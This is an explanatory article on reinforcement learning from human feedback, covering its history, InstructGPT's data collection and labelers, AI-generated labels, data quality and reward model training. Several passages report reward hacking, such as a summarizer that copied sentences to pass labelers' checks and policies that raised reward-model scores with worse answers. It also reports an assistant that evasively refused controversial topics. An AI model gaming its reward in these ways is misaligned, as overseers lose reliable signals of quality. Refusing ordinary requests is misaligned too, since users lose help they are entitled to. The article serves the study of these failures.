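# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for instruction following: design choices, model scale and outcomes

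## What instruction following is and how the method began

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. One of the main uses of RLHF is instruction following, which means doing what a written request asks, including its explicit constraints (such as length, language or format) and its evident intent. OpenAI first used the method in a product with InstructGPT, a family of models that became the default on its API in January 2022, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

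### Continuing a text and fulfilling a request

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of text, much of it from the internet. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it, and repeats. The result is a plausible continuation of the prompt, which is sometimes what the user wanted, since many web pages have a question followed by its answer. But in exam papers and lists of writing exercises, a request is often followed by another request. A base model may continue a prompt that way too, because next-token prediction does not inherently favor answers.

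*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares how GPT-3 and InstructGPT responded to a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), produced three more story prompts in French, none of which mentioned a frog. One was about a child with an imaginary friend. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training on human feedback, began the story, in which a lost and exhausted frog looks for transport and jumps into a time machine. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this difference, but they did not select among the outputs. They also note that InstructGPT often replies in English to requests in other languages.

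GPT-3 fails here despite having the ability it needs. In a second example, the prompt asks what a list does in a few lines of code, and GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one. On repeated tries it answers that question about half the time, and more careful prompting helps in general. OpenAI says the later training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. This is an interpretation rather than a measurement, but it fits the frog example reasonably well, since GPT-3 clearly knew French.

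### The parts of the method

The most direct remedy is to show the model good answers. A labeler, who is paid to write or judge answers, writes an example answer to a prompt, called a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the base model's training on these demonstrations, so that it learns to predict them as it earlier learned to predict web pages. The model is still learning by imitation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between two synonyms, and that it rewards the model for reproducing poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

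In a comparison, a labeler reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which doesn't require the skill to write either. A reward model is trained on many of these comparisons to give any answer to a prompt a single score, so that the higher-scoring of two answers is the one people would probably choose. The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that turns situations into actions. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. During reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

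The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, usually the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved away from the reference model's. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is then

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

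in units called nats. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it would reach 0.69 if the policy gave the first answer every time. In a longer text the contributions of the separate tokens add up.

RLHF systems usually subtract a penalty proportional to this quantity from the reward, because a reward model's scores are reliable only for text that resembles its training data. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried leaving out the penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and a model rewarded for cheerful continuations of book passages produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". In the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while the model was still being kept close to natural language. While the researchers slept, the model learned to continue innocent passages with fluent, sexually explicit text, which the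 instructions had told labelers to rate very low.

InstructGPT combines these parts in three steps. First, labelers write demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning on them turns GPT-3 into an SFT model. Labelers then rank several model answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and the rankings train a reward model. Finally, proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the SFT model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, subject to the KL penalty. Developers can repeat the second and third steps by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers.

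### From video clips to summaries, 2017–2019

The line of work that led to InstructGPT began with robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) started from tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which it is unclear how to write a reward as a function of a robot's sensor readings. A person can recognize success at such a task but may be unable to demonstrate it, especially for a robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape. Having a person score all of the behavior was also infeasible, because reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers instead used human feedback to train a reward model, which then scored the behavior.

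Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. The reward model learned to score clips so that the difference between two scores predicted which clip a contractor would pick, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts who will win.

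People judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the system learned substantially on most of seven games and beat conventional reinforcement learning on the driving game Enduro, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be confusing to judge. In a test with no true reward to compare with, a simulated hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers supplied in under an hour.

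When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for Pong using only comparisons collected at the start of training, it captured only part of the goal. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. The team concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy changes.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to text. They used GPT-2, a base model with 774 million parameters, and asked labelers to choose the best of four samples. The approach worked with little data when the goal was stylistic. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% of the time for vivid description.

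Training the model to summarize took 60,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had become what the researchers call a "smart copier", copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers slightly preferred a trivial baseline, the first three sentences of the source, to the model's summaries.

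Part of the explanation is that labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying. Copied sentences tend to be true. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries themselves, they found 26 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained only on human-written summaries. But accuracy does not explain why labelers ranked copied text above summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copying because it was quick, and that the model had learned to pass the check. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own".

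The agreement figures support this. Two researchers picking the best of four Reddit summaries agreed 61% of the time, where chance agreement is 25%. A researcher and a labeler agreed far less often, 46% of the time according to the paper's main text and 38% according to its appendix. Ziegler and colleagues put much of the blame on continuous collection, which the Pong result had favored. Labeling and training ran at the same time, so a careless worker's choices could already have been used to train the reward model by the time the labeling company identified that worker. They proposed batches as a compromise: collect comparisons, train and freeze the reward model, train the policy against it, then collect a new batch from the new policy.

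### The Reddit experiment of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, a team that overlapped heavily with Ziegler's, returned to summarization with larger models and paid much more attention to the labelers. They worked mainly with Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summary, and kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They produced their starting models by supervised fine-tuning on these summaries. Labelers then compared pairs of summaries from several sources, including the original writers, the starting models and successive trained policies. The team collected these comparisons in batches and trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far, which totaled 64,832 by the end. They then used PPO to train policies of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, each against a reward model of the same size.

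The smaller model's final policy was 18 nats from its supervised starting point, and the larger model's was 14 nats from its own. Over a 48-token summary, 18 nats averages about 0.37 per token, roughly the shift in the two-answer example above.

Most of the change from 2019 was in how the team worked with its labelers. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes about 80 contractors paid by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged. The researchers first did many of the comparisons themselves, then gave new labelers paid training that showed them, after some of their answers, what the researchers had chosen and why. The team also used a shared chat room and held occasional video calls about disagreements. Labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post, which revealed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would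 miss.

On a subset of comparisons with the most researcher labels, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the whole training set, estimated agreement between labelers and researchers was 73%. These were choices between two summaries, where chance agreement is 50%, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, which came from four-way choices. The labelers' response to copied text does suggest a real change. Ziegler's labelers had preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human summary 97% of the time, whereas simple extracts did poorly with the new labelers. The two projects filtered their Reddit data differently, so differences in the posts may explain some of that shift.

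The main result is how often labelers preferred each model's summaries to those the Reddit users wrote. They preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, in the form of human judgments, 61% of the time. For a supervised model about ten times larger, trained to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, it was about 70%.

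Length accounts for some of this preference. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models came to write summaries as long as the task allowed. To correct for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the identity of the two systems and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. This lowered the preference for the feedback models by about 5 percentage points, from 70% to 65% for the larger one. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback training and supervised training. Labelers also rated the feedback models higher for accuracy, coverage and coherence. In a separate test, however, optimizing the policy too strongly against the reward model made the summaries worse.

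A more serious gap is that Stiennon and colleagues did not test what their labelers could have achieved by spending the same hours writing excellent summaries for supervised training, which they judged prohibitively expensive. Collecting the training set took thousands of labeler hours, while the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on careful judgments beats one trained on existing Reddit summaries, but it does not show how much of the advantage comes from comparisons and reinforcement learning and how much from the labelers' care.

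It also tested the method on only one task, summarization. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. The models could also summarize news articles without further training, and the larger one did nearly as well as a model trained on news summaries. But this was still summarization, and researchers can more or less define a good summary in a page of instructions. Stiennon and colleagues expected the method to work wherever people can compare outputs, and named dialogue, translation and question answering among the candidates. They had not tried it on a mixture of arbitrary requests, where one reward model must score a story, a list of ideas and an explanation of some code, and labelers must work out from each prompt what its writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues later sorted the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending and found that 4.2% were for summarization.

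## Collecting prompts, demonstrations and human rankings

### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI needed examples of requests to train a model to handle arbitrary ones, but GPT-3's customers seldom sent it instructions. They wrote text for it to continue, such as "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked labelers to write the first prompts, which were of three kinds. For plain prompts, labelers made up any task, aiming for variety. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples, such as a request to give a tweet's sentiment followed by tweets marked positive or negative. For use-case prompts, they wrote requests that matched something applicants for API access had said they wanted to do. Another labeler first rewrote the applications as vague descriptions to keep the applicants anonymous.

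The first model trained on this material went into beta in early 2021, and users sent it the kind of instructions they had not sent GPT-3. Most later prompts came from people trying it in the Playground, OpenAI's web interface, where a notice told them that OpenAI could train on what they typed. The researchers left out prompts from customers' finished products because informed consent was harder to get there. They dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another, kept at most 200 per user, and filtered personal information out of the training data. They also split the training, validation and test data by user, so the final evaluation used prompts from customers who had none in the training data.

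This produced three training sets, of about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO.

| Training set | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT set is less varied than its size suggests. Labelers wrote 89% of its prompts, and the researchers turned each few-shot prompt into several. For instance, an instruction with five worked examples became five training prompts, each containing four of the examples and leaving the model to answer the remaining one. The demonstrations were also short, with a median of 18 tokens (about a sentence) for labeler-written prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

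Among customers' prompts in the reward model's data, 45.6% asked for generation (such as a story, an advertisement or a reply to an email), 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for brainstorming and 8.4% were chat. About a quarter of the reward model's training prompts had an explicit constraint. A language classifier marked over 96% of the data as English, and the researchers suspect the true share is 99% or more.

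### The labelers and their rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, keeping the team small so that researchers could talk with its members often. Candidates took a four-part screening test. They flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers by quality, and the researchers measured how often each candidate's choices matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally select contractors by demographics to build a varied team. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but the final choice was subjective.

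Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

To rank answers, a labeler first read the prompt and worked out what its writer wanted, skipping the prompt if the intent was too unclear. The labeler then scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it ignored the instruction or gave harmful advice. Finally, the labeler ranked all the answers, with ties allowed. Most of the answers came from SFT models and the rest from policies trained with PPO.

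Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 answers give 6 comparisons and 9 answers give 36. Over 33,207 prompts, this gives about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers removed ties. But all the pairs in one ranking reflect one person's reading of one prompt, so they carry less information than the same number of separate judgments.

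The training labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues hired this held-out group through the same companies but did not screen it, so the screening test evidently wasn't needed for consistency. They do not explain why the unscreened group agreed more.

The lower figure is close to the 73% agreement among researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries. *Align Anything* (2024), which covers text, images, video and audio, reports a similar 73.2% agreement on text answers. Having annotators describe an answer's faults in words raised agreement on text answers by only about one percentage point, but by eight points when the prompt combined text with an image.

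### Two orders of priority

OpenAI asked labelers to judge answers by whether they were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these criteria conflicted, labelers put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For example, if a user asked for dangerous advice, an answer that provided it would be preferred to a refusal under the training instructions, but not under the evaluation instructions.

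As an exception to the evaluation rule, labelers were to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application.

Ouyang and colleagues write that truthfulness and harmlessness are "what we really care about", but they did not prioritize them in training. Doing so would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not settled when it should. Labelers could not see how an answer would be used, and an abusive sentence that would be harmful in a customer-service chatbot might be useful for training a filter against abuse. Because risks vary by application, the researchers wanted developers to be able to adjust what a model refuses. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down innocent requests.

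Prioritizing helpfulness in the training labels caused a problem that the final evaluation could only reveal. The reward model learned from those labels, which gave it little basis for scoring a refusal above a helpful answer to a harmful request, and InstructGPT follows most such requests. For ordinary requests, the training and evaluation priorities probably lead to similar rankings on harm, since labelers marked only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as having sensitive content. The effect on truthfulness is wider, because a confident false answer can look helpful on almost any factual question.

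The InstructGPT researchers told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why the model sometimes hedges at length over simple questions. The labeling instructions also changed during the project, so the comparisons do not all follow exactly the same standard.

### Whose preferences the data records

InstructGPT learned from the choices of a particular group of paid labelers, and Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that it learned human preferences in general. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases, so the researchers' preferences also influenced the data. Customers determined which requests appeared in the data, and a customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use its product. A company might, for example, want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.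 For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees, so the group overrepresented those employees' networks. OpenAI adds that training on English instructions biases the model toward the cultural values of English speakers.

The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did, and reward models predict the choices of labelers outside their training data nearly as well as those of labelers in it. InstructGPT therefore did not simply learn the quirks of 40 people. But the held-out labelers came from the same two companies as the training labelers, so the result provides little evidence about the preferences of a wider population.

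Whether a narrow group of labelers is a problem depends on how its judgments are used. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labelers may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions bind the designers to some degree. Each role calls for different data collection. Testing labelers against the designers' answers makes sense if they extend the designers' judgment. If they represent the public, the designers need a random sample and should not expect its members to agree.

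OpenAI's screening for agreement with researchers fits the first role best. OpenAI also looked for labelers who could recognize speech offensive to many different groups, which is closer to the second. The selection process did not give labelers the third role, and Ouyang and colleagues say they are not presenting their labelers, customers or themselves as the right source of preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their method. To save money, they had only one person label most comparisons, so a pair on which people would split evenly looks the same in the data as a pair on which everyone would agree. A reward model can still learn something about average opinion, because similar pairs will sometimes have opposite labels. But the data cannot show who disagreed or why, and the average may be the wrong target. For text that mainly affects a minority group, Ouyang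 and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labelers from that group.

How much this matters depends on whether disagreement is mostly error. If every pair had one better answer and labelers made mistakes independently, 73% agreement would mean that each labeler picked the better answer about 84% of the time, and more labels would average out the mistakes. If people want different things, more labels would measure the division more precisely but not remove it.

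In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labeled each pair of answers. Labelers' preferences conflicted on 39% of pairs in the first dataset, which had four labelers per pair, and on 24% in the second, which had three to five. The researchers then read samples of these conflicting cases to identify the causes, allowing more than one per case. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled cases from the first dataset and 44% from the second. For example, two answers about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. An unclear request was a factor in about a fifth of cases. Errors in the answers, which some labelers may have missed or minded less than others, were a factor in 14% of cases from the first dataset and 24% from the second.

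Sorting the disagreements by cause required judgment, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Still, taste and ambiguity were such common causes that it is hard to attribute most of the disagreement to carelessness.

Reward models do not reflect these disagreements among labelers well. A large open reward model gave its higher-scored answer an average 76% chance of being preferred on pairs that most labelers had called a tie, compared with 84% on pairs where labelers agreed. Training on every labeler's vote instead of the majority's did not fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues were better able to tell divided cases from agreed ones with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer.

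Reinforcement learning can exaggerate a small majority. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves this for a choice between two answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the reward model captures this split exactly, and the reference model produces each answer half the time. People's odds of preferring A are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty raises these odds to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, so the policy gives answer A about 98% of the time. Real training may stop short of this optimum, but it pushes the policy in that direction.

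Outsiders can rarely check how companies handle these choices today. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that companies may publish how they intend their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, without revealing how they turn those intentions into instructions for labelers.

### AI feedback in place of human labels

Anthropic's early assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to label harmlessness. For each comparison, they gave the model a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

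Each label consisted of the model's probabilities for the two options, such as 0.7 and 0.3. This led to much better results than recording only the winner. The reward model's training data combined 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness with 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the test did not isolate the effect of using an AI labeler. Anthropic had collected the human harmlessness labels earlier, when it asked only for the less harmful reply, which probably favored evasion. For the new evaluation, it told crowdworkers to prefer replies that engaged with the question over equally harmless evasive ones. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions, which human labelers could also have followed. People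 also still decided what counted as harmless, because Anthropic's researchers wrote the principles, in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, relabel the answer pairs in existing sets of human comparisons. The order of the two answers affected the model's choices, so they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained one policy on each set of labels and asked people to judge the answers.

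Evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the supervised baseline 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. The figures for human labels were 73% and 64%, not significantly different from those for AI labels. Evaluators rated 88% of replies harmless with AI labels, compared with 76% with human labels and 64% for the baseline. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two did not improve on human labels alone. All the policies were small, however, and larger ones might benefit more from small differences in label quality.

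Other comparisons are less favorable to AI labels. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) found that a language model judging without examples did 9% to 36% worse than reward models trained on preference labels for the same kind of task. This is compatible with the Google result, because Mahan and colleagues tested the accuracy of the judgments, on material that favored the trained reward models, while Lee and colleagues tested the resulting policies.

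AI labelers can now agree with people as often as people agree with one another. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 sampled prompts, and a person and a language model agreed up to 90% of the time. Language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but this is weak evidence of quality because models with similar training can share a bias, such as one toward long answers.

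A small set of labels can also be extended to many pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) does this with a probe, a small classifier that works from a language model's internal activations. Four human judges compared policies trained on the probe's labels with policies trained on 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's public dataset, with 250 comparisons for each pairing. The probe's labels produced better results than the originals with identity preference optimization but worse results with direct preference optimization (DPO), though still clearly better than random labels. Both algorithms train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but DPO is more sensitive to wrong labels.

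### More data or better data

InstructGPT provided early evidence that training on more examples does not necessarily produce a better model. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. On customers' prompts, the two resulting models did slightly worse than the SFT model, which had only about 13,000 training prompts. The researchers attributed this to the kinds of task in the public collections and their lack of variety. The collections were weighted toward tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

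Newer work suggests that careful selection of comparisons matters at any dataset size. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) separates the pairs in Anthropic's public dataset into robust, ambiguous and non-robust ones, and finds that reward models learn faster and generalize better from the robust pairs. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025), policies trained on 40% of a dataset, about 24,000 pairs chosen by the paper's quality measure, beat policies trained on a random 40%. This shows that selection helps when size is fixed, but not that less data is better than more.

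Prompt quality may also matter. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that better-written prompts tend to come with preferred answers that score higher on an independent reward model. The reward model's scores often contradicted the order of preference in datasets labeled by GPT-4 or by averaging human scores. Some of those labels and some of the reward model's scores are probably wrong.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to get both quality and quantity. They started from 40 million comparisons, mostly from public sources. Human annotators checked a small part of these, and had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it. They could consult a language model but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labeled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The researchers focused this labeling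 on the kinds of pair that their current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs, and they used the resulting reward models to filter the rest automatically.

Liu and colleagues kept 26 million pairs. One of their reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The newer model also started from a newer base model, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the data alone. But when they removed parts of the process one at a time, they found that human checking, guided AI labeling and the annotation rules each contributed, in addition to scale.

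The clearest evidence that more data alone can fail to help comes from the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which need no human labels. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added five million new prompts to an original one million and saw no improvement. They used models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters.

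A likely reason was reward hacking, meaning that the policy had learned patterns that raised the score without improving the answer. The reward model compared each answer with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant that it rated the policy's answer as better. About 90% of the new prompts led to scores above 0.5, but when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references.

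Shen and colleagues then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, which were harder to exploit in this way, and added them to the original million. This improved performance, but performance fell when they raised the share of new prompts they kept to 20% and then 50%. They concluded that good prompts are scarce. Because their method takes the lowest-scoring prompts first, each increase also added prompts that were easier to exploit. Quantity and quality therefore changed together, so the result doesn't establish that adding more prompts is harmful in general.

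The full method also moved mathematics and coding prompts to the start of training. In human evaluations of the larger model, it raised the overall score from 64.4 to 67.6. Instruction following improved by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

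## Training a reward model on human comparisons

A comparison records which of two answers a labeler preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. Most reward models bridge this gap with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

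P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95.

Training searches for the scores that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns a quantity to maximize into one to minimize. For a single comparison, in which the labeler preferred answer w to answer l, this gives

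loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference of 0.8 means a predicted probability of 0.69 that a labeler prefers the first answer. The loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37 if the labeler did prefer it and −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17 if the labeler preferred the other answer. The strength of the correction equals the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not happen, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Confident errors therefore change the model most, and pairs that it already predicts well hardly affect it.

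The model assumes that all answers to a prompt lie on one scale. If A scores 0.8 higher than B and B scores 0.8 higher than C, the predicted probability that a person prefers A to C is σ(1.6) ≈ 0.83. No set of scores can represent a group in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A.

### From language model to scoring model

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. In an ordinary language model, this layer turns an internal vector (a long list of numbers that represents the text so far) into a score for every token that could come next. Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with a layer that outputs one number, so the model takes a prompt with a complete answer and outputs the answer's reward. The other layers keep what they learned from pretraining, so the model only has to learn from the comparisons which answers people prefer.

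InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters whatever the size of the policy, partly because a 175-billion-parameter version was less stable in training. The 6-billion-parameter model began as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on nine public datasets for tasks such as question answering. The researchers kept this starting point "mostly for historical reasons" and got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model.

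The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to both scores in the example above, to make 6.2 and 5.4, would leave the loss unchanged. Training therefore leaves the zero point arbitrary. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by a constant so that the labelers' demonstrations had a mean score of 0.

Adding one constant to every score does not make scores comparable across prompts. The loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so it would not change if every answer to one prompt gained 5 points and the answers to other prompts gained none. A poem and an explanation of some code may therefore both score 2 without being equally good.

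### Keeping each ranking together

Each ranking by InstructGPT's labelers yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues simply shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. It fit the particular answers in the training data and predicted new comparisons less well.

Shuffling the pairs from a ranking can cause overfitting because the pairs share answers. In a ranking of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so after shuffling it can contribute to eight separate updates of the model. One pass through the pairs is then closer to eight passes through the answers. Having only one judgment per pair makes the overfitting worse, because the loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other's, even if people would be closely divided. If 73% of labelers preferred A and the data recorded all their votes, the loss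 would be lowest at a gap of ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, but with a single vote it has no minimum at any finite gap.

The researchers solved the problem by treating all the pairs from a prompt as a single training example. The loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs:

loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × the sum of ln σ(r_w − r_l) over all pairs

Each answer contributes to only one update, and averaging the loss over pairs prevents a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. The method also takes less compute because the model processes each answer once and reuses its score in every pair. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy and loss on validation data.

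They trained for one epoch (one pass through the data), with 64 prompts in each batch. A batch could contain up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons, minus ties, which they dropped. Changing the learning rate by as much as 50% made little difference, but a second epoch quickly led to overfitting.

Training for one epoch became standard practice, though newer results suggest that it is not always best. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public comparisons with various settings. Eight of the 18 models they list as the best for their combination of base model and data were trained for two epochs.

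### What an accuracy of 72% means

To measure accuracy, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups. They trained reward models on the comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% by those in the held-out group, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

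Disagreement among labelers helps explain these figures, which look low for a model whose scores determine what the policy learns. The labelers agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons, and no reward model can reliably predict a choice that depends on which labeler makes it.

The best achievable accuracy depends on how the disagreement among labelers is distributed. If it comes entirely from independent mistakes, with each labeler picking the better answer about 84% of the time, two labelers will agree on about 73% of pairs and a perfect model will match about 84% of the labels. If labelers are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, they will still agree about 73% of the time, but a perfect model will match only about 73% of the labels. One label per pair is not enough to tell whether InstructGPT's reward model was almost as accurate as the data allowed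 or about 11 percentage points short.

Random mistakes by labelers shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores but mostly average out in training. Consistent mistakes are more serious. If labelers favor long answers whatever their quality, the reward model will learn to favor them too, and this bias will count as accuracy when the model is tested on more choices by the same labelers.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trace part of the problem to the standard design. The reward model's internal vector encodes an answer's length and any flattery of the user along with its content, and the last layer can use all of it. Their model, CausalRM, splits the vector into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second output layer learns to predict labelers' choices from the other part, while training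 adjusts the split to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original vector, so information about length has to stay in at least one of them, and a penalty on the first part encourages it into the second.

In tests on mathematics and dialogue, CausalRM's scores depended less on length and flattery than those of standard reward models, and policies trained on its scores performed better. However, the method has no independent information about what is irrelevant. If labelers chose longer answers, length helps to predict their choices, so the preference loss encourages the model to keep length information in the first part.

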